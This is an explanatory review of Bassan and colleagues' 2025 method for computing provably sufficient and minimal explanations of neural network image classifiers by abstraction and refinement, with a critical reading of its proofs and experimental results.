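# Shahaf Bassan and colleagues on faster provable explanations of neural networks by abstraction and refinement

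## Provable explanations before 2025 and why they were slow

A neural network classifier takes a list of numbers, called input features, and returns a class. The features might be the brightness of each pixel in an image, and the class might be the digit that the image shows. Engineers train such a network on examples instead of writing its rules by hand, so nobody can simply read off why it classified an image as a 7 and not as a 1. The field of explainable AI tries to supply such reasons. One common form of explanation is a subset of the input features that was enough to determine the prediction. Popular tools find this subset by sampling many variations of the other features and checking whether the prediction usually holds. A provable explanation comes with a proof that the prediction holds for every variation within a stated range, including those never sampled. Such proofs take a lot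 of computing time, and Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to reduce that time in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*. Shahaf Bassan, Yizhak Yisrael Elboher and Tobias Ladner are equal first authors of the paper, with Matthias Althoff and Guy Katz as co-authors.

Bassan is a doctoral student under Katz at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Bassan writes on a personal homepage that some of the strongest interpretability methods still rest on "hand-waving" arguments and are therefore hard to trust fully.

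Bassan made the case at more length in June 2025, in a talk to the verification seminar of IARCS, an Indian computer science association. The abstract (IARCS, *Formal XAI*, 2025) describes many existing explanation methods as unreliable because they are heuristic. Bassan wrote on the slides, "If we can't trust the explainer, we can't trust the model" (*Formal XAI*). Taken literally, this is too strong, since testing or a direct proof that a model behaves well can also justify trusting it. The claim is more convincing where people rely on the explanation itself. Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VERIX*, imagine a dermatologist whose diagnostic model gives an explanation that mentions only skin lesions. If patients with similar lesions but different skin tones get different diagnoses, the explanation is wrong and hides the bias the dermatologist most needs to know about.

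There is some evidence that the worry is not idle. Wu and Barrett's team tested Anchors, a well-known sampling tool that aims at subsets which are almost sufficient. They took 100 of its explanations for handwritten digits and 100 for road signs, kept the explanation in place and overlaid it on other images from the same collection. After 1,000 such changes per image, 37 of the digit explanations and 15 of the road-sign explanations still gave the original prediction every time. (Swapping in other images is a harsher test than the small changes that most provable explanations cover, so the figures do not compare the two approaches on equal terms.)

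In the same slides, Bassan said that verifiers, the programs that produce the proofs, could handle under 100 neurons in 2017 and about 10 million in 2023–2025, but still did not apply to state-of-the-art models. The 2017 figure is rough, since Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved properties of networks with 300 neurons in *Reluplex*, although they reported that earlier dedicated tools could handle only 10 to 20.

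### Sufficient, minimal and smallest

Let x be an input with n features, let f(x) be the class that the network predicts for it, and let S be some subset of the features. Then S is a sufficient explanation if

f(z) = f(x) for every input z such that zᵢ = xᵢ for each i in S, and |zᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for each i not in S.

This means that the prediction never changes when the features in S keep their values and all the others move by up to ε, in any combination. The number ε is the perturbation radius. Bassan and colleagues also state the definition for other measures of distance.

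The choice of ε matters because the proof does not cover larger changes. *Towards Formal XAI* (Bassan and Katz, 2022) used an older, stricter definition in which the free features may take any value. A bounded radius is easier to work with and more realistic for many inputs, but someone has to choose it, and too small a radius can make the explanation uninformative. For an image of a handwritten 0, Wu and colleagues found that at a radius of 1% of the brightness range, every pixel could be free at once. The empty set was therefore a sufficient explanation, which showed only that the prediction was stable. At 5%, 10% and 100%, progressively fewer pixels could be free.

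The set of all features is always sufficient but useless as an explanation, so researchers look for small explanations. A minimal explanation is a sufficient explanation from which no single feature can be dropped. It is not necessarily the smallest one, as a three-feature example from Bassan and Katz shows. Each feature is 0 or 1, the input is (1, 1, 1), and free features may take either value. Features 1 and 2 are sufficient together but not alone, so {1, 2} is minimal. But feature 3 is sufficient by itself, so {3} is the smallest explanation. One rule that behaves this way is "predict the class if feature 3 is on, or if features 1 and 2 are both on".

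Finding a smallest explanation is much harder than finding a minimal one. The standard method collects the sets of features whose change can flip the prediction, then looks for the smallest set that shares a feature with each of them. Listing all those sets may take exponential time, and the final search is NP-complete. Most work on neural networks has been limited to minimal explanations.

### What a query asks, and why it is hard

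A query to a verifier consists of a condition on a network's input and a condition on its output, which describes the bad case. The verifier checks whether any input meets the first condition while its output meets the second. If it shows that no such input exists, it has proved that the bad case never happens in the region defined by the input condition. If it finds one, that input is a counterexample.

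A single query of this form can decide whether a set of features S is a sufficient explanation. The input condition fixes the features in S and keeps the rest within ε of their original values. The output condition is that the network predicts a class other than f(x). When S is empty, this is the ordinary robustness question that verifiers were built to answer, which is whether any small change to an input can change its class.

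The difficulty comes from the neurons. Many networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes max(0, v), leaving positive values unchanged and turning negative values into 0. If the case that applied to each ReLU were known, the whole network would reduce to linear equations, which computers solve efficiently. But the case can vary from one input to the next within the region, so a naive search over n ReLUs may have to split the problem into 2ⁿ linear ones.

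Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves every instance quickly. Membership in NP is the easy half, since anyone can check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it once. For the other half they translate 3-SAT, a classic hard problem, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which is true if at least one of three true-or-false terms is true, and the question is whether some assignment makes all the clauses true together. In the translation each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and a negated variable becomes 1 − x. A clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes

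y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)),

which is 1 if any term is 1 and 0 if none is. The network adds up the y values. With m clauses, its output can reach m only if the formula has a satisfying assignment. (A few extra ReLUs force the inputs to lie close to 0 or 1.) A verifier that was fast on all ReLU networks would thus be fast on all of 3-SAT.

This result concerns the worst case, and verification is often faster in practice. Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues built, splits a ReLU into its two cases only when necessary. In their main tests, on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs, it never went more than 69 splits deep. Even so, the running time can rise steeply as the region grows. For one of their test inputs, proving robustness took 6 seconds at a radius of 0.01 and 14,560 seconds, about four hours, at 0.1.

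### Greedy deletion

One query tests one candidate set. To arrive at a minimal explanation, researchers have generally used greedy deletion, which Bassan and colleagues take as their baseline:

1. Start with S as the set of all features, which is sufficient.
2. Take the next feature i and ask the verifier whether S without i is still sufficient.
3. If the verifier returns a proof, remove i from S, so that i is free from now on. If it returns a counterexample, keep i.
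4. Repeat until every feature has had its turn.

S is sufficient at every stage because a feature is removed only after a proof that the remaining ones suffice. S is also minimal after one pass, because a feature that had to stay early on cannot become removable later. Suppose the verifier finds a counterexample z when the algorithm tries to free feature i. In z, only i and the features already free differ from the original input. Later steps free more features and never fix one again, so z would still be allowed if i were freed later, and it would still change the prediction.

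The order of the pass still affects the result. In the three-feature example, a pass that starts with feature 3 frees it, then fails to free 1 or 2, and ends with {1, 2}. A pass in the order 1, 2, 3 frees the first two features and ends with {3}. Both results are minimal, but only {3} is smallest. Practical systems therefore rank the features and try to free the least important ones first.

The argument also requires a complete verifier, which always returns either a proof or a counterexample. An incomplete verifier sometimes returns "unknown", and the algorithm must then keep the feature to be safe. The resulting explanation is still sufficient but may be larger than necessary.

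Greedy deletion makes one query per feature. An image from MNIST, the standard test collection of handwritten digits, has 28 by 28 pixels, so explaining one prediction takes 784 queries, each an instance of an NP-complete problem. If each query took one minute, the explanation would take about 13 hours. Each freed pixel also adds a dimension to the region that the next proof has to cover, so later queries tend to be slower.

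### What the early systems could handle

The first attempts at provable explanations of neural networks worked on tiny networks. Wu and colleagues describe an earlier system, from 2019, that handled networks with one hidden layer of 15 or 20 neurons, trained to tell two digits apart.

In a 2023 TACAS paper, Bassan and Katz tried to reduce the number of wasted queries. They first looked for single pixels whose change alone flips the prediction. These belong to every sufficient explanation, and the queries that find them are fast because all other pixels stay fixed. They also used binary search to free runs of unimportant pixels together, and reused old counterexamples to show quickly that further pixels had to stay. Their networks had 784 inputs, hidden layers of 30 and 10 neurons, and 10 outputs. On the 100 MNIST images where the network was least confident, with a limit of one hour each,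 the method settled 40.4% more features than the earlier approach and gave explanations 9.7% smaller on average. A parallel search for lower bounds showed that the explanations were on average at most 1.61 times the size of the smallest one for digits, and 1.19 times for a similar collection of clothing images. An hour was still often too short, even though the networks had only 40 hidden neurons. Every run finished only when Bassan and Katz grouped the pixels into patches and used whole patches as explanations, but the explanations were larger.

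VeriX, which Wu and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2023, runs greedy deletion with a bounded radius. It orders the pixels by how much deleting or inverting each one changes the network's confidence, and starts with those that change it least. On MNIST, at a radius of 5%, explanations averaged 181 pixels with this order and 294 with a random one. Wu and colleagues call their explanations "optimal", meaning minimal but not necessarily the smallest possible. They also applied VeriX to road signs and to camera images from a taxiing aircraft.

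In their tests, running time rose quickly with network size. At a radius of 3%, one MNIST explanation took 161 seconds for a network with two hidden layers of 10 neurons, 616 seconds with two layers of 30, and 4,957 seconds (about 83 minutes) for a small convolutional network, the usual type for images. For road signs, the convolutional case took three and a half hours. To explain larger networks, Wu and colleagues had to use an incomplete verifier. With it they explained predictions of a road-sign network with 106,416 ReLUs in under two and a half hours, but could no longer guarantee that the explanations were minimal. On the small MNIST network, switching to the incomplete verifier raised the average explanation size from 181 pixels to 331. So by 2023 users could get provably minimal explanations for very small networks, but explanations for larger ones were guaranteed only to be sufficient.

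### Abstraction and refinement

The 2025 work combines greedy deletion with an older idea from model checking, the automatic verification of hardware and software designs, which often have too many possible states to check directly. In *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement*, Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2000) check a simplified model that groups many states into one and allows everything the real design allows, and possibly more. A property that holds for the simplified model therefore holds for the design. If the check produces a counterexample, they test it on the real design and report it to the user if it is genuine. If it is spurious, meaning that it exists only because of the simplification, they use it to choose which group of states to split before checking again. In their small example, they merge a traffic light's green and yellow states into "go". The merged model can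 stay at "go" forever, which is a spurious counterexample to the claim that the light always returns to red. On a Fujitsu chip design of about 10,000 lines, which two versions of an existing checker had failed to verify, the method found a subtle error after three refinements. Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019) applied the idea to neural networks in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*. They merge neurons so that the smaller network's output is never below the original's, so a proof that the smaller network's output stays under some limit holds for both. They tested the method on the collision-avoidance networks, with properties that included robustness to small input changes, and in most cases the verifier ran significantly faster with abstraction than without. The networks on which it finally reached an answer were only modestly smaller, averaging 269 neurons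 against 310. Each of those runs checked one property of one network, whereas greedy deletion requires hundreds of closely related checks on the same network, and many of them, about pixels that hardly matter, may need far less precision than the rest.

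## The 2025 method: explain a smaller network first, then enlarge it

Bassan and colleagues still use greedy deletion, with its hundreds of queries, but they run each query on a small abstract network first and enlarge that network only if the proof fails. This works only if a proof about the small network also holds for the original. To guarantee that, they use a construction that Ladner and Althoff (2023) developed for ordinary verification in *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification*.

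### Removing neurons safely

Ladner and Althoff look for neurons whose outputs barely vary under the input changes a query allows. For example, a sigmoid neuron outputs a number between 0 and 1, and on a given image many such neurons stay very close to 0 or to 1 however the free pixels change. The next layer doesn't need these nearly constant neurons to supply a constant, because it already adds one, called the bias.

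Write the next layer as σ(Wh + b), where h holds the outputs of the current layer, W the weights, b the biases and σ an activation function such as ReLU. Let B be the neurons to remove and R the ones that remain, and let I_B be intervals that contain every output the neurons in B can produce in the region. The construction replaces the next layer with

σ(W_R h_R + b′), where b′ = b ⊕ W_B I_B.

Here W_R and W_B are the columns of W that belong to the two groups, and ⊕ adds every value of one set to every value of the other. If a removed neuron outputs between 0.98 and 1 and its outgoing weight is 3, the next neuron's bias grows by 2.94 to 3. Ladner and Althoff call this merging because they picture a single constant neuron replacing a whole group before the constant moves into the bias. Bassan and colleagues adopt the step as their Lemma 1.

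Because the new bias is a range, the abstract network returns a range for each class score even when its input is a single point. The original score always lies inside that range, which can be proved layer by layer. For any allowed input z, both networks start with z itself. Suppose that at some layer the original values h lie in the abstract network's set H′. The original network next computes σ(W_R h_R + W_B h_B + b). By assumption h_R lies in H′_R, and h_B lies in I_B because those intervals contain every value the removed neurons can take in the region. The result therefore lies in σ(W_R H′_R ⊕ W_B I_B ⊕ b), which is the abstract network's next set. The same step applies at every layer up to the output.

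A classifier predicts the class with the highest score, so these ranges give a test for explanations. Let t be the original class. A set of features is a sufficient explanation of the abstract network if, for every allowed input, the bottom of t's range is at least as high as the top of every other class's range. The original scores lie within the ranges, so t wins in the original network too. (The definition counts a tie as a win for t.)

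Ladner and Althoff choose which neurons to remove by grouping those whose whole interval lies within a tolerance δ of a shared value. For fully connected layers they mostly use the values at which the activation function levels off, such as 0 and 1 for a sigmoid. In convolutional networks the shared value can be anything, because neighbouring pixels of similar colour produce similar outputs. In one photograph of a truck, 21 groups covered all 3,072 colour values when each could move by 0.01. The program searches for the δ that leaves the desired share of neurons, called the reduction rate ρ. It pushes plain intervals one layer ahead, which takes little computation, and removes neurons before running a more precise and computationally demanding analysis on what is left.

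The reduced network is valid only for the region used to compute those intervals and for regions inside it. In greedy deletion, each query frees a feature that every earlier query held fixed, so the new region never lies inside an earlier one. The method therefore has to build a new abstract network for each query.

Ladner and Althoff measured how far a network can shrink before proofs start to fail. They used a sigmoid network for handwritten digits, with six hidden layers of 200 neurons, and let every pixel change within a radius of 0.005. With 37% of the neurons left, they could still verify 99% of the images that they could verify on the full network. With 24% left, this fell to 69%. The early queries of greedy deletion free only a few pixels, so they should work with even smaller networks.

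### Two toy networks

Bassan and colleagues illustrate the idea on a network with three inputs, three hidden ReLU neurons and two class scores:

h₁ = 2x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃

h₂ = 2x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃

h₃ = x₁ + x₂ + 5x₃

y₁ = 2h₁ + h₂ + h₃

y₂ = h₁ + h₂ + 5h₃ + 10

All features lie between 0 and 1, so the hidden values are never negative and the ReLUs change nothing. The input (0, 1, 1) gives scores of 15 and 46, so the network predicts class 2. If features 2 and 3 stay fixed while feature 1 takes any value from 0 to 1, h₁ and h₂ range over [3, 5] and h₃ over [6, 7], which puts y₁ in [15, 22] and y₂ in [46, 55]. These ranges do not overlap, so the prediction stays class 2 and {2, 3} is a sufficient explanation.

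In the abstract version, one neuron with the range [3, 7] replaces all three hidden neurons, and its outgoing weights are the sums of theirs. The first score then lies in 4 × [3, 7] = [12, 28] and the second in 7 × [3, 7] + 10 = [31, 59]. These ranges are wider but still do not overlap, so the small network is enough to prove the explanation.

With only feature 3 fixed, the hidden ranges grow to [1, 5], [1, 5] and [5, 7], and the merged neuron's range grows to [1, 7]. The scores lie in [4, 28] and [17, 59], which overlap, so the proof fails. Bassan and colleagues then split the merged neuron, keeping h₁ and h₂ together and giving h₃ its own neuron again. The score ranges become [8, 22] and [37, 55], which no longer overlap, so feature 3 alone is sufficient.

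They point out that they simplified the merging here and that adding up weights this way is not sound in general. It is safe in this network because all the weights are positive. Suppose instead that two neurons, each with the range [3, 5], had outgoing weights of 1 and −1. The weights would sum to 0, so the merged neuron would contribute nothing, although the original two could together contribute anything from −2 to 2.

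Lemma 1 avoids this by keeping a separate interval and weight for every neuron it removes, and it also gives tighter ranges on the same toy network. Removing all three hidden neurons gives [15, 22] and [46, 55] when features 2 and 3 are fixed, and [8, 22] and [37, 55] when only feature 3 is fixed. Plain interval arithmetic on the full network gives the same ranges, so the overlap that made the split necessary came from the simplification.

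Real merging loses the connection between values that move together. In the full network, raising x₁ raises both scores, and y₂ exceeds y₁ by at least 31 when features 2 and 3 are fixed. Once the scores are treated as two unrelated ranges, the largest provable lead is 46 − 22 = 24. With only feature 3 fixed, the provable lead is 15, while the true minimum is 29.

That loss is harmless here, but it decides the outcome in a second example, from the paper's appendix, which applies Lemma 1 properly. It has four features, all equal to 1 and free to move by 0.1, and five hidden neurons. The network predicts class 1 if its output y is positive. Two hidden neurons stay at 0 throughout, and the rest of the network is

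h₃ = 0.1x₁, h₄ = 0.2x₂, h₅ = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 1.3x₄,

y = h₅ − 5h₃ − 5h₄.

Feature 2 has no effect on the output, because the x₂ in h₅ and the −5h₄ cancel. At a reduction rate of 20%, only h₅ remains and everything else is folded into the bias. With feature 1 free, the output range is [0.05, 0.35], which is positive, so the proof succeeds. With feature 2 free as well, h₅ lies in [1.5, 1.9] and the bias in [−1.65, −1.35]. The reduced network doesn't capture that the two move in opposite directions, so the output range widens to [−0.15, 0.55]. At 40%, h₄ is back in the network, so the verifier can use the cancellation again and the range returns to [0.05, 0.35].

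### The algorithm

Algorithm 2, the full procedure, starts like greedy deletion with every feature fixed. It then repeats these steps:

1. Take the next feature i, starting with those to which the prediction is least sensitive. Build an abstract network for the region in which i and all the features already freed can move. The first abstract network keeps 10% of the neurons.
2. Ask the verifier whether the other features are sufficient on this network. If it returns a proof, free i and go on to the next feature.
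3. If there is no proof, take a counterexample from the abstract network and run the original network on it. If the original prediction changes too, keep i for good and go on to the next feature.
4. If the original prediction does not change, the counterexample is spurious. Raise the reduction rate by 10 percentage points and go back to step 2. At 100% the query runs on the original network.

For each new feature, the method starts at the reduction rate where the last proof succeeded. Later queries tend to be harder, so returning to a coarser network that was already too imprecise would rarely help.

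In the appendix example, feature 1 can be freed when the network is at 20% of its full size, and feature 2 at 40%. Feature 3 cannot be freed at 40%, where the output range is [−0.05, 0.45], but it can be on the full network, where the range is [0.05, 0.35]. Feature 4 cannot be freed even on the full network, because the input (0.9, 1, 0.9, 1.1) is a counterexample with an output of −0.08. The explanation is therefore {4}.

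Step 3 can save a lot of work. Running the original network on one input takes almost no time, and a genuine counterexample, even one from the 10% network, shows that the feature belongs in the explanation. Many such features may therefore never need a query on a large network.

In the hardware-checking method of Clarke and colleagues, a spurious counterexample triggers refinement and determines which group of states to split. In Algorithm 2, it only triggers the next enlargement, and the neurons' output ranges determine which neurons return. This is simpler, but a refinement step may bring back many neurons that had nothing to do with the failure.

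A single feature can take up to ten queries, whereas greedy deletion makes one per feature. Bassan and colleagues bound the total running time by (n + ξ) times the time of the slowest query, up to a constant factor, where n is the number of features and ξ is the number of extra queries caused by refinement. The method makes more queries in total, so it saves time only if enough of them succeed on small networks.

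### Which guarantees survive

Five propositions give the method's guarantees. Proposition 1 is that any explanation sufficient for an abstract network is also sufficient for the original, because the original network's scores lie inside the abstract network's ranges.

Propositions 2 and 3 extend this to the networks in between. This requires the ranges of the larger abstract network to lie inside those of the smaller one. A fresh reduction to 20% might remove neurons that the reduction to 10% had kept, so the proof only allows neurons to be removed from the larger network if they are already missing from the smaller one. The larger network's ranges can then only be narrower, and narrower ranges never make two separate classes overlap. A set that is sufficient at 10% is therefore also sufficient at 20%, and so on up to the original.

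Minimality carries over in the opposite direction, from large networks to small ones (Proposition 4). Suppose a set S is sufficient for both networks and minimal for the original. If S stayed sufficient for the abstract network after losing a feature, the smaller set would also be sufficient for the original by Proposition 1, so S would not have been minimal. A set that is minimal for the small network may not be minimal for the large one. In the appendix example, {2, 3, 4} is minimal for the network with one hidden neuron, since freeing any of the three features lets the output fall below zero, but {4} alone is sufficient for the original network.

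A user can therefore stop the algorithm at any time and get a set that is provably sufficient for the original network, though the set may contain features that a longer run would have removed.

By Proposition 5, a completed run produces a minimal explanation, the same set that greedy deletion finds if it takes the features in the same order. This is because a proof on an abstract network or a genuine counterexample settles a feature as a check on the original network would, and the method eventually uses the original network to check any feature that remains open. As with greedy deletion, the result need not be the smallest explanation.

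### Where the minimality proof needs a complete verifier

The proof of minimality in Proposition 5 is by contradiction. If the final explanation still contained an unnecessary feature i, no genuine counterexample for i would exist, so step 3 could not have kept it. The sufficiency check would therefore have succeeded at some point, on the original network at the latest, and the algorithm would have freed i.

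The last step assumes a complete verifier. Algorithm 2 has no rule for when the verifier returns "unknown" on the original network, because its inner loop ends only with a proof or a genuine counterexample. If the program keeps the feature in that case, as greedy deletion does, the explanation is still guaranteed to be sufficient but no longer guaranteed to be minimal.

The experiments used CORA, a toolbox from the Technical University of Munich that computes with approximate sets. As Ladner and Althoff describe it, CORA represents the possible values of a layer as a zonotope, a shape defined by a centre and a list of directions along which the values can move together. It computes linear steps exactly. At each nonlinear neuron, it replaces the curve with a straight line plus a margin of error, so the final set contains every real output and usually some impossible ones. If that set extends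 into another class, the real outputs may or may not.

CORA's developers have dealt with a similar ambiguity. When the toolbox tested whether one set contains another, a result of "false" could also mean that the test had failed to decide, according to *CORA v2026* (2025), Technische Universität München's announcement of the version that added sufficient explanations. That version also returns a certificate to show which meaning applies.

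Bassan and colleagues note that exact answers are possible for piecewise-linear networks, such as those with ReLU neurons, but two of their three main test networks use sigmoids. Even where a complete verifier exists, it may run out of time. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban make this point about minimal explanations in general in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2026), since verifiers routinely need time limits on large networks. With a time limit, the method's explanation may also differ from the one greedy deletion returns. Bassan and colleagues expect theirs to be smaller when both algorithms have to stop early.

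Their first toy network happens to show the gap. They present {3} as a minimal explanation of the original network. If feature 3 is free as well, interval arithmetic puts y₁ in [0, 22] and y₂ in [10, 55]. The ranges overlap, so there is no proof, even on the full network with nothing merged. But substituting the formulas for the hidden neurons gives

y₂ − y₁ = 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 19x₃ + 10,

which is at least 10 for all features between 0 and 1. Class 2 always wins, no counterexample exists, and the empty set is already a sufficient explanation. A verifier that works with plain intervals would keep feature 3 anyway. The set {3} is sufficient, as promised, but it is minimal only in the sense that interval bounds cannot prove anything smaller.

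## The 2025 experiments: how much time was saved and on which networks

Bassan and colleagues tested Algorithm 2 on image classifiers for MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). They used CORA as the verifier for both Algorithm 2 and greedy deletion, so any difference in time on these datasets comes from the abstraction.

### The networks and what the radius covers

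The MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks come from an annual competition for verifiers. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021) describes the 2021 edition. The MNIST network has six hidden layers of 200 sigmoid neurons, though Bassan and colleagues list seven in their appendix. The CIFAR-10 network uses ReLUs and has two convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones. The competition had three such networks, with 2,568, 4,944 and 10,528 ReLUs. The layer sizes in the appendix match none of them, because they give the first fully connected layer 32,768 inputs, more than the total number of ReLUs in the largest network. Judging by the running times, the main experiment used the largest of the three.

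The team trained its own network for GTSRB. It has two convolutional layers with 16 and 32 filters, average pooling after each, and a fully connected layer of 128 neurons, all with sigmoid activations. It classifies 84.8% of the signs correctly. The three colour values of each pixel count as one feature, so an explanation can contain at most 1,024 pixels, compared with 784 for MNIST.

The perturbation radius was 0.01 for MNIST and GTSRB. For CIFAR-10 it was 0.001, because the team found that network "not very robust". How much these radii let a pixel change depends on the scale of the pixel values, which Bassan and colleagues do not state. The competition's CIFAR-10 networks take values from 0 to 1. If the other two do the same, as is common, a radius of 0.01 lets a free pixel become about 2.6 levels lighter or darker in an ordinary 8-bit image, which has 256 levels of brightness per colour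 value. A radius of 0.001 allows a change of about 0.26 levels.

Nobody would notice either change, and the CIFAR-10 one is smaller than an image file can record. Files store whole levels, so two different 8-bit images differ by at least one level somewhere. The CIFAR-10 proofs therefore cover no 8-bit image except the original. They describe how the network behaves immediately around that image, at values between those a file can hold. The competition used a radius of 0.012 for the MNIST network, close to the team's choice, but larger radii of 0.012 and 0.024 for CIFAR-10.

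The small radius also limits what a reader can conclude from the pictures of explanations. In one traffic-sign example, the method drops the red ring around the sign from the explanation while still using the coarsest network, and Bassan and colleagues comment that the ring does not seem very important. The proof shows only that altering the ring's colours by two or three levels does not change the prediction, not whether the network would still recognise the sign if the ring were blue or missing.

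On MNIST, the team also measured how the radius affects the explanation's size and computation time. At 0.007, or 1.8 brightness levels, the average explanation had 59 pixels and took 53 seconds. At 0.012, or 3.1 levels, it had 219 pixels and took 110 seconds. Raising the permitted change by little more than one level thus made the average explanation almost four times as large. The standard deviation of the size at 0.007 was 96 pixels, well above the mean, so many images probably needed very few fixed pixels or none.

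### Time per explanation

The main results are averages per image, and the team averaged the running times over 100 images. The last three rows show how many pixels were left in the explanation when a time limit stopped the run.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time, greedy deletion | 208 s | 1,838 s | 23,504 s |
| Time, Algorithm 2 | 122 s | 1,181 s | 10,235 s |
| Time saved | 41% | 36% | 56% |
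| Time limit for the sizes below | 100 s | 1,000 s | 10,000 s |
| Pixels, greedy deletion | 409 | 449 | 502 |
| Pixels, Algorithm 2 | 204 | 308 | 231 |
| Pixels, best fixed reduction rate | 286 | 311 | 293 |

The time needed to explain a traffic sign's classification fell from six and a half hours to a little under three. Explanations that slow are still practical only for a few selected cases. The team does not name its hardware, and its average time for the same MNIST setting varies between tests (122 seconds here, 95 in the radius test and 90 in another), so times from different tests are only roughly comparable.

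The time per query helps explain why the savings are not larger. On GTSRB, an average query took 1.9 seconds at a reduction rate of 10% and 15.7 seconds at 90%. Greedy deletion on the full network took about 23 seconds per pixel. If every query had succeeded at 10%, the explanation would have taken about half an hour. Most of the remaining time must have gone into queries that needed a larger network and repeating queries after failed proofs.

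There was less time to save on MNIST. A query took about 0.27 seconds on the full network and 0.08 seconds with 10% of the neurons, so it was only about three times as fast. Part of each query's time, such as the time spent building the abstract network, presumably doesn't depend on how many neurons are left.

On CIFAR-10, query times hardly changed between reduction rates of 50% and 90%, staying between 0.90 and 0.93 seconds, but greedy deletion needed about 1.8 seconds per pixel on the full network. Removing the first tenth of the neurons appears to have halved the time, and removing the next four-tenths to have saved almost nothing more. One possible reason is that a large share of the ReLUs stay at 0 throughout such a tiny region. The program can remove all of those at once without losing precision, so the networks at 70% and 90% may be nearly the same. If so, much of the saving on CIFAR-10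 came from discarding inactive neurons rather than from refinement.

### Smaller explanations under a time limit

Bassan and colleagues also report that their explanations are half the size of those from earlier methods on MNIST and less than half the size on GTSRB. The difference is due only to the time limit, since both algorithms would end with the same set if a complete verifier let them finish. When a run stops early, every pixel it has not yet reached stays in the explanation, so the slower method produces the larger set.

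The time limits also happen to fall where the gap in explanation size is wide. Each is slightly below the average time that Algorithm 2 needs to finish and roughly half of what greedy deletion needs. A longer limit would narrow the gap, and a long enough one would close it. The smaller explanation is still a benefit to someone who can spend only 100 seconds per image.

The order in which the algorithm tries the pixels affects the size of the explanation, and more running time does not remove this effect. On MNIST, explanations averaged 153 pixels when the algorithm began with the pixels to which the prediction was least sensitive, 176 when it ordered them by Shapley values, another common measure of importance, and 231 when it used reading order. The running times were almost the same, between 90 and 98 seconds.

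To test what refinement adds, the team also ran versions with a fixed reduction rate. The coarsest networks were fast but soon stopped making progress. At 10%, the average explanation still had 507 pixels on MNIST and 851 on CIFAR-10. The best fixed rates did much better, as the last row of the table shows. Refinement made explanations 28% smaller than the best fixed rate did on MNIST and 21% smaller on GTSRB, but less than 1% smaller on CIFAR-10. The best rate was 50% for MNIST, 90% for CIFAR-10 and 70% for GTSRB, so a user would not know in advance which one to choose. Refinement removes the need to guess, which may be its main practical use on networks like the one for CIFAR-10.

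One entry in these results looks like a copying error. For GTSRB at 10%, the preprint gives 502.4 pixels with a standard deviation of 101.7, the same figures as for greedy deletion. The average at 20% was 705 pixels, and the coarser network at 10% should leave more than that.

### Does the saving grow with the network?

On their conference poster, Bassan and colleagues list "Scales to larger models" among the method's advantages. In the paper they write that its benefits become "significantly more pronounced in larger models with more nonlinear activations". The three main networks cannot settle this, because they differ in images, activation function and radius as well as in size. The best evidence comes from a smaller test in the appendix, which compares the competition's three CIFAR-10 networks:

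| Network | ReLUs | Greedy deletion | Algorithm 2 | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2,568 | 472 s | 335 s | 29% |
| Medium | 4,944 | 1,045 s | 781 s | 25% |
| Large | 10,528 | 1,953 s | 1,383 s | 29% |

The percentage of time saved stays about the same as the networks get larger. From the smallest network to the largest, the number of ReLUs rises by a factor of 4.1, and the running times of both methods rise by the same factor, so the saving grows from 136 to 570 seconds. If the trend continued, the faster method could explain a network about 1.4 times as large in the same amount of time. Three networks from one family are weak evidence for a general rule, and the pattern might differ for sigmoids or for much deeper networks. But this is the only test in the paper that varies size while keeping the rest fixed, and it does not support the claim that larger models benefit more.

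The networks are not especially large by the standards of earlier work either. The road-sign network that Wu and colleagues explained with an incomplete verifier had about ten times as many ReLUs as the largest of these three. To explain it, they gave up the guarantee that explanations are minimal, but CORA does not provide that guarantee either. In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, including Bassan and Katz, later called their new method the first to scale to large networks while reducing explanation size.

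The activation function seems to matter more than network size. For each image collection, the team trained or obtained a ReLU network and a sigmoid network, then compared explanation sizes under a time limit. With ReLUs, Algorithm 2's explanations were smaller than greedy deletion's by 14% on MNIST, 31% on CIFAR-10 and 17% on GTSRB. With sigmoids, the reductions were 50%, 46% and 54%. The comparison is rough because the time limits differed between versions, but the reductions were larger with sigmoids on all three collections. This fits the way the method builds its abstractions, since a sigmoid levels off at both ends and a ReLU only at one. The headline figures for MNIST and GTSRB both come from sigmoid networks, so they may be too optimistic for the many image networks that use ReLUs.

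(The 54% uses the GTSRB explanation size from the main results, 230.6 pixels. In the preprint's comparison of activation functions, the same entry is 101.7, which is the standard deviation printed beside greedy deletion's result in the main table. With 101.7, the reduction would be 80%.)

### The aircraft and text tests

The paper's most striking result is on TaxiNet, a benchmark for guiding an aircraft along a taxiway. The network takes a 27-by-54-pixel greyscale camera image and estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline. Because the output is a number rather than a class, a set of pixels counts as sufficient if the estimate stays within a chosen tolerance. Algorithm 2 took 36 seconds on average and left 699 of the 1,458 pixels in the explanation. Bassan and colleagues compare this time with the 8,815 seconds that Wu and colleagues reported for VeriX on a convolutional network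 of the same design, which makes Algorithm 2 appear almost 250 times as fast.

Very little of that factor can be confidently credited to abstraction. Wu and colleagues used a complete verifier, Marabou, with a limit of 300 seconds per query, whereas CORA computes only approximate ranges. The VeriX runs used a radius of 3% of the brightness range on an AMD Ryzen 7 5700G desktop processor, while Bassan and colleagues give neither the radius nor the hardware for their runs. A smaller radius alone could make the queries far easier. Wu and colleagues also did not report the size of their explanations in this test, so it is unclear whether the faster method was less precise.

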